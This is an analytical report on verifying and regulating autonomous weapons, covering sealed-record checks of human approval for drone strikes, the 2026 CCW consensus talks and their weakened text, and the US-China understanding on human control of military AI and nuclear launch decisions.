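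The scheme is weaker for drones that destroy themselves in the attack. Altmann suggests that, just before impact, such a drone send its data to the control station, where a computer would calculate both hashes. But no glass box would survive on the weapon to provide independent evidence. If jamming cuts the link after the operator has chosen a target, nobody can later check whether the drone switched targets. Altmann acknowledges that the rules for these weapons still need work.

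### Finding the strikes that nobody reports

Inspectors could not check the record of every attack in a large war, so Altmann proposes that they check some at random and others in response to complaints. If 1% of the registered drones' attacks had no human approval, and each of those left a faulty record, inspectors who checked 300 records at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record.

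An army that wanted to cheat, though, would use drones without glass boxes, and their attacks would never be in the sample. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes a similar problem in nuclear inspections, where a system designed around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Somewhat reassuringly, none of the programmes involved produced a weapon before the state abandoned it or others discovered it. But a workshop that assembles small drones is much easier to hide than a nuclear plant.

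Altmann lists some outward signs of cheating, such as reactions that seem too fast for a human, or a swarm that splits into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could control. These signs would not appear if a single drone attacked a parked lorry slowly enough for a human to have made the decision.

He expects the scheme to add negligible cost, because armies already record their remote-controlled attacks. However, eleven years after the original proposal, he was still calling for researchers to build and test the scheme and to study systematically how states could cheat.

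### Limits that an outsider can see

A treaty could also limit features of an attack that outsiders can observe. *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), the expert group's draft, called on states to restrict the types of targets a weapon can attack autonomously, as well as the number, duration and area of those attacks.

Suppose a treaty allowed autonomous attacks only on military vehicles within 10 kilometres of the front. If a drone hit a petrol station 30 kilometres behind the front, the attack would be a breach unless a human had approved it. Inspectors would know which record to request, and the army would have to produce it. Without a sealed record, inspectors could not tell whether the attack was a breach, because a remotely controlled drone could lawfully fly that far. States could avoid this by applying the limit to all armed drones, but few armies would give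 up long-range strikes under human control.

Some limits are harder to check than others. A drone's wreckage shows where it attacked and often what it hit, but not how long it had been searching. Its battery or fuel tank shows only the longest it could have searched. The number of attacks is easier to check for a drone with a single warhead, since it can attack only once.

States could also tell each other how they review new weapons, including which tests an autonomous weapon must pass and which software changes require a new review. That would show what an army considers acceptable without exposing its test results, but it would not show how crews use the weapon in war. Altmann would add exchanges of photographs and other data on each type of drone, inspections of bases, and visits to military exercises. An observer who saw two operators running fifty drones would have good reason to ask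 whether a person was approving each attack.

### Why data centres are easier to watch

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements concerns limits on training large models. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, say inspectors could visit data centres, count the AI chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could also track the chips from the factory, because the supply chain is narrow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says policymakers like to regulate computing power because they can detect, measure and withhold it more easily than data or a model's abilities. It adds that policymakers tend to assume the technical controls will work without showing it.

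Inspectors inside a data centre cannot tell what the chips are doing just by looking. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) contrasts this with uranium, whose level of enrichment helps inspectors distinguish civilian fuel from weapons material. Scher and Thiergart think most of the methods they describe need years of research before they can be used, although they expect physical access to make up for some of the missing technology. Oxford AIGI, an AI governance group at the University of Oxford, is cautiously optimistic about verifying AI but doubts that companies' own tools will reach the level of security that states demand in arms control.

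These methods do not work well for drones. Scher and Thiergart treat 5,000 chips as a small-to-medium quantity and worry that several sites of that size could jointly train a large model. A drone needs only a small computer, so chip inspections that ignored small quantities would miss every drone. A limit on large training runs would not stop an army from training the much smaller model needed to recognise a tank.

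Whistleblowers would be more useful. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to help verify many kinds of claims. An engineer who removed the approval step from a drone's software would know about the breach long before any inspector. Gubrud and Altmann would legally require soldiers and citizens to report violations, though reporting one's own army in wartime takes unusual courage.

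Aarne and Petrie consider putting their tamper-resistant devices into drones to prove that the drones need a human in the loop. If a device only reports, an army could switch it off at any moment. The arrangement might still last if both sides wanted proof and could respond in kind, as in an assurance game. A device that blocked unapproved attacks would give a stronger guarantee, but they do not know how to stop an army from replacing it with an unrestricted chip when war breaks out.

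Inspections also give rivals a chance to spy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes how this could undermine an agreement on AI training. States restrict access to protect their secrets. This leaves more doubt about compliance, so opponents of the agreement demand more intrusive inspections. Better AI analysis makes the problem worse because it can extract secrets from data that once seemed harmless.

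Sealed records reduce the problem, because inspectors at first receive only hashes and times. Gubrud and Altmann say that a thief who stole the database would get only gibberish. That seems slightly too optimistic, since the times alone could reveal how many attacks an army made and when.

### Does a rule need verification to bind?

Many experts doubt that states would accept a strict limit on autonomous weapons if they could not check one another. Altmann notes that an American commission on AI and national security called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable". The commission also recommended looking for ways to verify it. Lamberth and Scharre (2023) think states could ban some military uses of AI, but only if the ban were clear and states could verify compliance. Fujimoto and Benz warn that limits on military AI may bring little security without credible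 checks. They point to the Biological Weapons Convention, whose members have negotiated for decades without agreeing on a formal verification system.

Gubrud and Altmann reply that states regularly respect several laws of war that have no inspections or other compliance measures. Their examples are the bans on bullets that expand in the body, fragments that X-rays cannot detect, and blinding lasers.

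But armies gave up little by accepting these bans, so the examples are weak evidence for a rule that covers drones on a battlefield where signals are jammed.

Better technology would not necessarily end the dispute. The US Senate rejected the nuclear test-ban treaty in 1999 after a debate in which verification was a major issue. The National Academies then examined the technical questions in reports published in 2002 and 2012, but the United States has still not ratified the treaty. Altmann adds that governments have sometimes used doubts about verification as a pretext for opposing arms control. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year for a complete test ban and the United States wanted seven. Each government chose its number by deciding how much uncertainty it could accept, not by scientific calculation. They eventually signed a treaty that left out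 underground tests.

Paul Nitze, a former American deputy defense secretary quoted by Mittelsteadt, said verification should detect any militarily significant violation early enough for the other side to respond and deny the cheater the benefit. Sealed records would not meet that standard if an army updated its drones the night before an offensive, because inspectors might not open the first record until months later. Gubrud and Altmann expect the development and testing of powerful autonomous weapons to be too large to hide, so intelligence agencies might notice in time. That is plausible for a new kind of swarm, but less so for a drone that already recognises tanks and needs only human approval to attack.

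Sealed records are better for holding people responsible for particular attacks than for preventing a surprise. States could start using them this way before there is any treaty. Altmann suggests that states let a trusted intermediary hold the hashes and later confirm that a recording is authentic. A country could do this even if its rivals refused. It would learn nothing about their drones, but after a disputed strike it could produce evidence that its own had waited for an order.

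## What can treaty talks achieve when a single state can block them?

Even when a single state can block them, treaty talks can produce a shared definition and a deadline, but they have not yet produced a new limit on autonomous weapons. In September 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW agreed for the first time on what such a weapon is, but only after cutting several measures for controlling it. In November they extended the talks by two years without deciding whether the result will be binding. Governments that want a treaty sooner could negotiate one elsewhere, but the states whose armies worry them most probably wouldn't join.

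### How a veto changes a draft

Because the CCW decides by consensus, a government that objects to a proposal needs no allies and doesn't have to offer an alternative.

Talks that require consensus can avoid a weak result if every government wants some agreement, because each will give up a little to avoid ending up with none. Geith (2026), in *Lowest Common Denominator*, finds that this has not happened in the talks on autonomous weapons. Several great powers consistently oppose new rules and weaker states form coalitions to gain influence, a combination that keeps the sides from converging. A government that is content with no treaty loses nothing when talks fail, so the others have little to threaten it with. Coalitions make compromise harder because a position that fifty governments have worked out among themselves is hard to adjust in the last hours of a conference.

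One deleted paragraph shows how the rule affects a text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December 2025 draft, said that states "shall refrain from" making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully. By September 2026, some delegations would not accept "shall" in the paragraph on manufacturing because it is treaty language. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, thought "should" was no better because it might make existing duties sound optional. He removed the paragraph and left the subject for future negotiations, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the 3 September session.

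The veto also leads states that oppose the cuts to ask for less. In den Bosch told delegates that day not to list what they wanted, since the report could contain only what all 128 parties could accept. Switzerland then called his revised text the minimum basis for moving forward and warned that further deletions would endanger the whole package. Brazil said that more dilution would be "untenable". Over the next day and a half the text lost several more provisions, and both countries joined the consensus anyway. They probably preferred a weak text to none, but the states that wanted the cuts had no reason to take such warnings seriously.

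Russia would extend the veto to which topics are discussed. At a preparatory meeting in September, its delegate said the review conference could hold targeted discussions on new issues only if the proposals already had consensus. He was objecting to talks on explosive weapons in towns and on gender, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Under that approach, a single state could block a discussion that might have changed other governments' minds.

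### The text of September 2026

The United States ended the year closer to the majority than it began. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports that in March the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. It argued that existing law does not require the stricter standards and that they could restrict legitimate military capabilities. That same week, the number of states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70, according to WILPF, the women's peace organisation. By September it was 76. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 70 of them were CCW parties, a majority of the membership.

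The experts officially adopted their report on 4 September, but the delegates finished in the early hours of the 5th. In den Bosch had stopped the clock on the evening of the 4th, a diplomatic practice that lets talks run past a deadline and still officially meet it.

The talks' main achievement was the characterisation of a lethal autonomous weapon system. It kept the word "lethal". According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, China, Israel, Russia and the United States had insisted on the word in earlier sessions, against the wishes of most other states. Before the adoption, the chair stated for the record how the group understood two other phrases, according to a United Nations transcript.

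The first was "is capable of", which means a weapon falls under the characterisation if it can identify, select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, whatever its designers mainly intended it to do. A drone with both a supervised and an autonomous mode would be covered even if its crew approved every strike. This partly closes a gap that makes human-oversight rules hard to enforce. However, a drone that needs a software update before it can choose targets might not count until somebody installs the update.

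The second phrase was "specific group of targets". A weapon that attacks such a group falls outside the characterisation only if the people planning or carrying out the attack chose the group, such as a particular formation, themselves. If they give the weapon a category and it selects which objects in that category to attack, the characterisation covers it. The American Directive 3000.09 makes the same distinction, which probably made the wording easier for the United States to accept.

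The measures for controlling these weapons did less well. The table compares earlier drafts with the adopted report, based on descriptions by Human Rights Watch, the ICRC and several delegations.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability | Required in July 2026 | References removed |
| Weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited in December 2025 and July 2026 | Prohibition removed |
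| Significant changes to the weapon's mission | Only with human intervention, in December 2025 | Requirement removed |
| Weapons modified after approval | Review after significant changes, in December 2025 | Requirement removed |
| Ethical considerations | "Due regard" in December 2025 | Reference removed |
| Design and development | Covered along with use in December 2025 | References removed |

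Suppose an army sends out a drone to look for tanks, and the drone's software begins to treat lorries as targets because it has seen them travelling with tanks. The December draft called on states to ensure that a weapon could not make such a change without human involvement. The July draft would also have required the weapon's behaviour to be traceable, so that investigators could work out afterwards why it had attacked a lorry. The adopted report includes neither measure, though it still requires control and human judgment. A careful government might adopt both measures to meet that requirement, but other states could not point to an agreed text that obliges it to do so.

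Brazil complained that the references to predictability, reliability and traceability had been in every earlier version. That isn't quite right, because the December draft did not use those words and instead called for the people responsible for a weapon to be able to anticipate and control its effects "adequately". According to the United Nations transcript, Ireland complained more narrowly that the words had been in the chair's draft of June 2026.

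Even the agreed standard of human control is weaker than it looks. Just before delegates adopted the report, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged them to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". But those who welcomed the adopted report, including the American delegate, spoke of "control and human judgment", an order in which "human" describes only the judgment. A government could argue that software may exercise the control, as long as a person used judgment earlier.

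Human Rights Watch blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States" for weakening the text. Austria said that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reports that Washington wanted flexibility on human judgment. These accounts broadly agree but don't show which government removed which clause. The American delegate gave a milder explanation for one gap, saying that the group had not had enough time to settle when modified weapons need a new review.

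Some governments accepted the report only because it commits them to so little. Türkiye said for the record that the elements create no new obligations, that "control and human judgment" adds nothing to existing law, and that the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. The ICRC had called the July draft a strong basis for negotiations and wanted to add to it. In September its delegate told the preparatory meeting that the adopted report mostly restated general rules of the law of war rather than giving specific guidance to the people who build and use the weapons. The ICRC still considered the report a sufficient basis for a treaty, because negotiators could restore what had been lost.

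### Two more years to "elaborate"

States had put forward three positions when the review conference opened on Monday 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The United States wanted five years to draft non-binding guidelines. Russia had said in September that it would accept a new mandate for the expert group, provided that the group remained a forum for discussion.

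The conference could not start on any of this because Russia blocked the agenda, demanding that observers, including the ICRC and campaign groups, speak only at the end of the session. IBTimes UK reported that no other state supported the demand, but one state's objection was enough to block the agenda, and the president adjourned the session. Further Russian objections to the rules of procedure led to the cancellation of some formal meetings, according to diplomats cited in InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report. Delay helps a state that wants a weak outcome, even if it later drops its demand, because the others have less time to improve the text. The dispute also kept the parties from reviewing how well they were carrying out the convention's existing rules.

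After arguing over a few words through the last night, negotiators agreed early on Saturday 21 November to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. The previous mandate, quoted by the United Nations (2025), had asked the experts only to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument" and had left open what kind of instrument it would be. The group has therefore moved from listing what an instrument might contain to producing one. It may also recommend the instrument's legal form, including a binding protocol, according to A News. But the consensus rule still applies, so any party can reject the draft, the legal form or both in 2028.

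Each side gave something up. The treaty's supporters did not get the word "negotiate" or a commitment to binding law. The United States got two years instead of five and no promise that the result would be non-binding. Russia accepted more than a forum for discussion.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said the way to a binding instrument was "still open". She acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026 and urged governments to start work on Monday. The ICRC regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" and told states to find a way to deliver what 163 of them had called for in October. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Beatrice Fihn of the advocacy group Lex International said it amounted to "pushing the can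 down the road", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

Nakamitsu has a point about the verb "elaborate". UN committees that "elaborate" a convention usually draft it, as the committee behind the UN's cybercrime convention did, so the experts can write treaty text if they choose. The campaigners doubt what will happen after that. The previous group worked for 30 days over three years and lost much of its text on the last day. The new group faces the same deadline pressure in 2028, and the states that benefited from that pressure in September have no reason to settle earlier.

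### Three places to write a rule

None of the available routes could bind a major power against its will. Even a CCW protocol binds only the states that accept it. The United States, for example, wasn't bound by the protocol banning blinding lasers until it joined, more than thirteen years after the ban was adopted. Russia could therefore avoid an obligation without using its veto, by declining to join. The veto stops other states from writing a rule in the forum where Russia sits, and from claiming that the rule expresses the view of all the major military powers.

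| Route | Who would be bound | How soon | What the major powers could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the CCW | States that accept a protocol; nobody, if the instrument is non-binding | Text in 2028 at the earliest, then national approval | Block or weaken the text, or approve it and not join |
| Separate treaty | States that join | Perhaps one to three years after talks begin | Stay out, keep their weapons, discourage allies from joining |
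| General Assembly | States that join a treaty it adopts; the vote itself binds nobody | Perhaps one to three years after a vote to start | Argue for a weaker text, vote against it, boycott the talks, stay out |

The time estimates are rough. In October 1996, Canada invited governments to write the mine ban treaty, and they signed it fourteen months later. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to draft because it would have to regulate some weapons as well as ban others.

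Staying in the CCW keeps the major armies' experts in the talks. Singapore argued for this in September, saying that a premature treaty would "hardly be considered effective" if the states most capable of building autonomous weapons were outside it. At the same meeting, the United States offered to let states exchange information on how they apply the law of war to these weapons. Such exchanges would be useful even without a treaty, and they might end if the talks moved elsewhere.

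Panama suggested exploring a little-used procedure in Article 8 of the CCW, under which a majority of the parties can call for a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that already support negotiations would be enough. But the conference would have to adopt any new protocol in the same way as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus, so a single unwilling state could still block the protocol.

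A separate treaty would let willing states restore everything they lost in September, including the ban on unpredictable weapons, and add a ban on weapons that target people. However, fewer states might join than now favour negotiations. South Africa supports a treaty but warned against moving the talks outside the CCW, and South Korea and India also oppose parallel efforts. Joining would also require countries that fear an attack to limit their own weapons while their likely enemy did not.

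The UN General Assembly offers a middle course. Every UN member can take part, including more than sixty that do not belong to the CCW, and the major powers can argue their case but cannot veto the result. So far the Assembly has left the drafting to the CCW parties in Geneva, asking them in its 2025 resolution to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". It would have to vote again to start its own talks.

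The Assembly has adopted a blocked treaty before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria prevented consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. Its supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority within a week. Russia and China abstained, but China joined in 2020. That is an encouraging precedent for other treaties on which China abstains, although the export controls did not restrict the Chinese army's own weapons. The 2017 nuclear ban treaty is less encouraging. States negotiated it within a year under an Assembly mandate, but no country with nuclear weapons has joined.

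### Would a treaty without the major powers matter?

Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon's 2023 revision of its directive and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, doubts that binding rules can keep up with the forces they are meant to govern. In February 2026 he wrote that UN negotiations risk becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities" (quoted by Hiebert). Diplomats stress the dangers of military AI while armies hurry to adopt it. Horowitz was writing about UN efforts in general, including those the major powers attend, but his point applies even more to a treaty they don't help write or carry out. Negotiators who had never seen how a modern swarm works might ban something harmless or leave a loophole obvious to engineers.

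*Crunch Time on Killer Robots* (2021), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard's human rights clinic (IHRC), called for states to begin negotiations elsewhere if the CCW could not agree to hold them. Its argument is that governments already disagree about what existing law allows, so one state may develop a weapon that another considers unlawful, with no specific rule to settle the matter. A treaty would supply that rule. It would not bind states that stayed out, but other governments, courts and journalists could judge them by it. The same year, a representative of Stop Killer Robots proposed that willing states agree first and then put political pressure on the others, as they had on antipersonnel mines, according to Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter*.

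An invented scale, from 0 for a text that merely repeats existing law to 10 for a complete ban, helps show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose all states would accept and comply with a CCW text scoring 1, while a separate treaty would score 8 but cover only the 10% of the world's autonomous weapons that belong to its members. Multiplying strictness by coverage gives 1 for the CCW text and 0.8 for the treaty, so Horowitz's worry seems justified. But if the treaty also led outsiders to accept restraint worth 0.5 on their 90% of the weapons, its total would rise to 1.25, and it would do more good than the CCW text.

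Whether to leave the CCW thus depends on how much a separate treaty would influence states that don't join it, and on how strict a text the CCW can produce. Earlier bans influenced outsiders mainly when the weapon was worth little to them. The CCW's September report counts in favour of leaving. If the ICRC is right that the report mostly recalls general rules, it adds almost nothing, and even a small treaty could add more. Russia also seems to think that an agreed standard matters, since it spent a week obstructing one, though obstruction takes little effort.

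States can pursue more than one route. In 1996 the CCW parties, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on limited rules for mines, and the next year other governments signed a complete ban. For autonomous weapons, the major powers could similarly accept a weak protocol or guidelines in the CCW while willing states sign a stricter treaty of their own. The danger is that the major powers could use the weaker text as an excuse, saying they already follow an international standard.

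The option of leaving could also improve the talks in Geneva. Russia and the United States now have little to fear from a failure in 2028, but they would have more to fear if failure led directly to negotiations in which they had no veto. This works only if they believe the other states will leave. After the 2021 review conference also sent the subject back to the experts, Stop Killer Robots called the forum a dead end and said the work should continue elsewhere, but most governments stayed. To make the threat credible this time, the treaty's supporters could ask the General Assembly before 2028 to schedule negotiations that begin automatically if the CCW fails to agree.

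## Can an understanding between Washington and Beijing fill the gap?

An understanding between the United States and China could fill part of the gap that the treaty talks leave, but the one American officials described in November 2026 would not clearly limit any weapon that either army wants. The only source for its military content is a television interview with the US Treasury secretary. The two countries' understanding about nuclear launches is better documented, and it was easier to reach because neither country wanted a machine to make the decision to launch.

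### From Lima to Shenzhen

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House announced this in a statement, adding that both leaders wanted to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. An official Chinese summary echoed the point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. Officials from the two countries had held formal talks on AI in Geneva that May, but apparently did not discuss who decides on a nuclear launch. Separate talks on nuclear arms had stalled, and it was not clear whether the statement would lead to anything further.

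During Xi's three-day visit to Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump's government agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, hold a dialogue on AI in November, and sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a meeting just before the summit as the countries' first AI dialogue, which is true only if the earlier Geneva talks don't count. Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and said of its technology, "I'm not looking to open it up."

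Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on relations with China, described the planned dialogue in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and "for keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to alert each other directly to serious incidents. None of his reported remarks concerned weapons. Six days later the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, and on 19 November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen.

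### One conversation, three accounts

Bessent gave CNBC a broad and a narrow version of his account on 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes both. In the broad version, humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) In the narrow version, SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and nobody should launch a "major military operation" without human involvement.

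China's state news agency gave a different account. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua attributes this to Xi alone and does not call it an agreement, although it reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship. The article does not mention military AI or quote Trump on AI.

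Xi's wording was not new either. *'Always under human control'* (Stan, 2026) reported the phrase from his September visit, and China's disarmament ambassador had said much the same about weapons in June. His wording is therefore weak evidence that China conceded anything in Shenzhen.

Xi's word, "control", is stronger than Bessent's "involved". A soldier who launches a drone and then loses contact with it has been involved in the attack but has no control over what the drone does next. But Bessent was clearly talking about armed force, while Xi may have been thinking of commercial models that escape their developers.

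Trump gave the third account at a press briefing on the same day as Bessent's interview. Bessent described an agreement already made, but Trump said that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American broadcaster NPR, noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

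No written statement from the talks includes the agreement, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. The leaders could have included it in the joint declaration they approved with Vladimir Putin the same day. The full text, in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. It promises a dialogue on nuclear risks but does not mention AI. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, as of 28 November, neither government had explained how the understanding on military AI would work, and nothing published since appears to do so.

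Bessent was in the room, so he is unlikely to have invented the agreement. Xi probably said something that an American could fairly summarise as agreement, since China has endorsed human control for years. But none of the three accounts describes a new restriction on what officers in either army may do.

### What counts as "major"?

Bessent did not define a major action, and "major" could refer to the size of an attack or to its consequences. If it refers to size, a commander can stay below the limit by dividing the attack. For example, if "major" meant more than 50 drones, he could send 300 in six groups of 50 and let software decide when each group should leave. If it refers to consequences, a single drone that sinks a destroyer could qualify, but the commander might not know the attack was major until the ship had sunk.

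The verb "launch" matters just as much. A human is nearly always involved in launching even an autonomous weapon system, because someone has to activate it. An admiral might order 200 drones into a strait at dawn and let them choose their own targets until dusk. A human would have launched that operation, but no human would be in the loop or on the loop for any of the attacks.

The table applies Bessent's two versions to some cases.

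| Case | Does it break the broad version? | Does it break the narrow version? |
|---|---|---|
| Software starts a missile attack on enemy air bases by itself | Yes | Yes |
| An admiral sends out 200 drones that choose their own targets | Only if a human must take part in each choice | No, because a human launched the operation |
| A single drone, sent out by a soldier, finds and destroys a radar | Only if a human must take part in the choice | Probably not, because one strike is not "major" |
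| An unmanned boat mistakes a warning shot for an attack and fires back | Only if a human must take part in the decision | Unclear; one shot is small, but it could start a war |
| A ship's gun shoots down missiles in automatic mode | Only if a human must approve the shots | Probably not |

Under the narrow version (first row), neither government could connect its sensors to its missiles and let a computer begin a counterattack. That would remove one way a technical fault could start a war between them, though there is little sign that either wanted to build such a system.

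A strict reading of the broad version would require a human in the loop for every target. The United States is unlikely to have agreed to that. Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons after senior review, the Navy's Phalanx guns have automatic modes, and ten days after the interview a Pentagon team was setting deadlines for the new Autonomous Warfare Command. If launching a weapon counts as human involvement, the broad version is compatible with all of this but adds little to the narrow one.

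The scope of the term "super intelligence" (SI) is also unclear. Bessent used it for AI in general, but software that recognises a tank in a drone's video has no exceptional ability at anything else, and a government could claim that a drone using it contains no SI. The White House said in September that both leaders had agreed to use the term. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said only that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording. The two sides could therefore accept the same text but disagree about which systems it covers.

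Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the limits need to be clear. China's army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. Unless someone specifies which decisions must stay with humans, Liao argued, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. He also complained that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Without them, negotiators can hardly know which actions to call major.

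### Why nuclear launch is the easier case

A national leader may never have to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, while the armies in Ukraine make thousands of strike decisions every month. Requiring a human to make the nuclear decision therefore needs no extra staff. It also adds little delay, since a long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive.

Leaders also have little wish to give the power to launch nuclear weapons to a machine or anyone else. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership, but by most accounts it still left the final decision to officers in a bunker. Nuclear launch is therefore the case in the two-state game where each state is better off showing restraint whatever its rival does. Biden and Xi could agree to keep humans in control of launch without giving anything up, even though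 their governments could not agree on how many warheads each should have.

The agreement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information behind it. In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false. If AI software had filtered the data and wrongly confirmed the attack to Moscow, a human would still have made the decision, but on worse evidence. The danger may grow in China's case. Asia Financial cites a Pentagon forecast that China will probably keep much of its arsenal at higher readiness by 2030, which could leave its leaders less time to question a warning.

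The General Assembly's 2025 resolution on nuclear command would have covered more of this process, because it also applied to the control and communications systems behind the decision. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Britain, France, North Korea, Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. Six of the world's nine nuclear-armed states voted, at least formally, against human control of nuclear command.

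China did not vote against the text on AI. The UN's account does not name the countries that voted in favour or abstained, so China may have done either, or not voted at all. China does vote against nuclear texts it dislikes, as it did on the same day, when it was one of five countries to oppose a resolution on a common roadmap to a world without nuclear weapons. It probably had no strong objection to the text on AI, but that is all one can infer.

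The UN's account gives no reasons for the nine votes against. Hostility to human control is unlikely to explain three of them, because in 2022 Britain, France and the United States jointly promised to keep humans in control of all actions critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons. They may have objected to the text's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, and to receiving demands about their command systems from an Assembly in which most members have no such weapons. Russia's reasons are harder to guess.

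If the objection was to the Assembly and its wording, the dialogue on nuclear risks that Trump, Xi and Putin announced in Shenzhen would be a better place for such a promise, because it includes Russia and has no disarmament language. Putin said nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The lack of enforcement matters less than usual for a rule that all three would follow in their own interest.

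### What two governments can do faster than 128

The best argument for a two-power understanding is that it includes the two countries most worried about each other's weapons. An American military planner focused on the Pacific gains more from China's restraint than from that of a hundred small countries, and a treaty without China cannot secure it. The understanding also covers the two governments with the most money to spend on military AI.

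Two leaders can also move quickly. The Shenzhen meeting came eight weeks after the September summit, whereas the parties to the CCW have just given themselves two more years. Russia could not hold up the Shenzhen talks by objecting to the agenda. Unlike a treaty, a political understanding does not need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, which matters to a president whose party lost control of Congress in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting.

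The communication channels may be more useful than the principle. Suppose a Chinese unmanned boat fires on an American patrol ship in the South China Sea and kills two sailors. American officers don't know whether an admiral ordered the attack. If Chinese officials call within minutes, say the software misread the ship's movements and report they have recalled the other boats, the Americans have a reason to wait. But a government that had ordered the attack could give the same excuse, so the call would be more convincing with evidence, such as a sealed record of the operator's commands.

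It is uncertain which line Washington and Beijing would use. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* describes the AI dialogue as a way for the two countries to notify each other of threats related to the technology, which could include a cyberattack by a rogue model or a drone that opens fire. The planned military memorandum could also cover the drone incident. Either line works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

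The United States and the Soviet Union made a more exact agreement in 1972 to stop dangerous encounters between their warships. It forbade captains to simulate attacks on the other side's ships, among other things, and officers from the two navies met every year to go through complaints. They needed no inspectors because each crew could see what the other ship was doing. Washington and Beijing could copy this by agreeing, for example, that armed unmanned boats will stay a certain distance from the other navy's crewed ships. A captain can measure that distance even if he can't tell who or what is steering the boat.

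### Two leaders and no inspectors

The Shenzhen understanding has no such detail and no provision for checking compliance, so each army must rely on the other's word. Nobody yet has a reliable way to confirm in advance that a drone will wait for human approval, and Trump's reluctance to open up American technology makes inspections even less likely.

Such an understanding also depends heavily on Trump and Xi. In Shenzhen, Trump told Xi that they would "never have a problem" while they were in charge, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has two years left in office. Biden left office soon after the 2024 statement was published, and American policy on landmines has shown how easily one president can undo another's restraint. An unwritten understanding is even weaker, since a successor may not know about it and could abandon it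 without announcing anything. Xi could also truthfully say that China never published such a commitment.

Other disputes between the two countries could end the agreement on military AI sooner. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", but the same officials are also fighting over chips. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures against the new American restrictions, and the two countries' trade truce runs out in January. Past quarrels have repeatedly interrupted their military contacts, and a promise that was never written down would be easy to drop.

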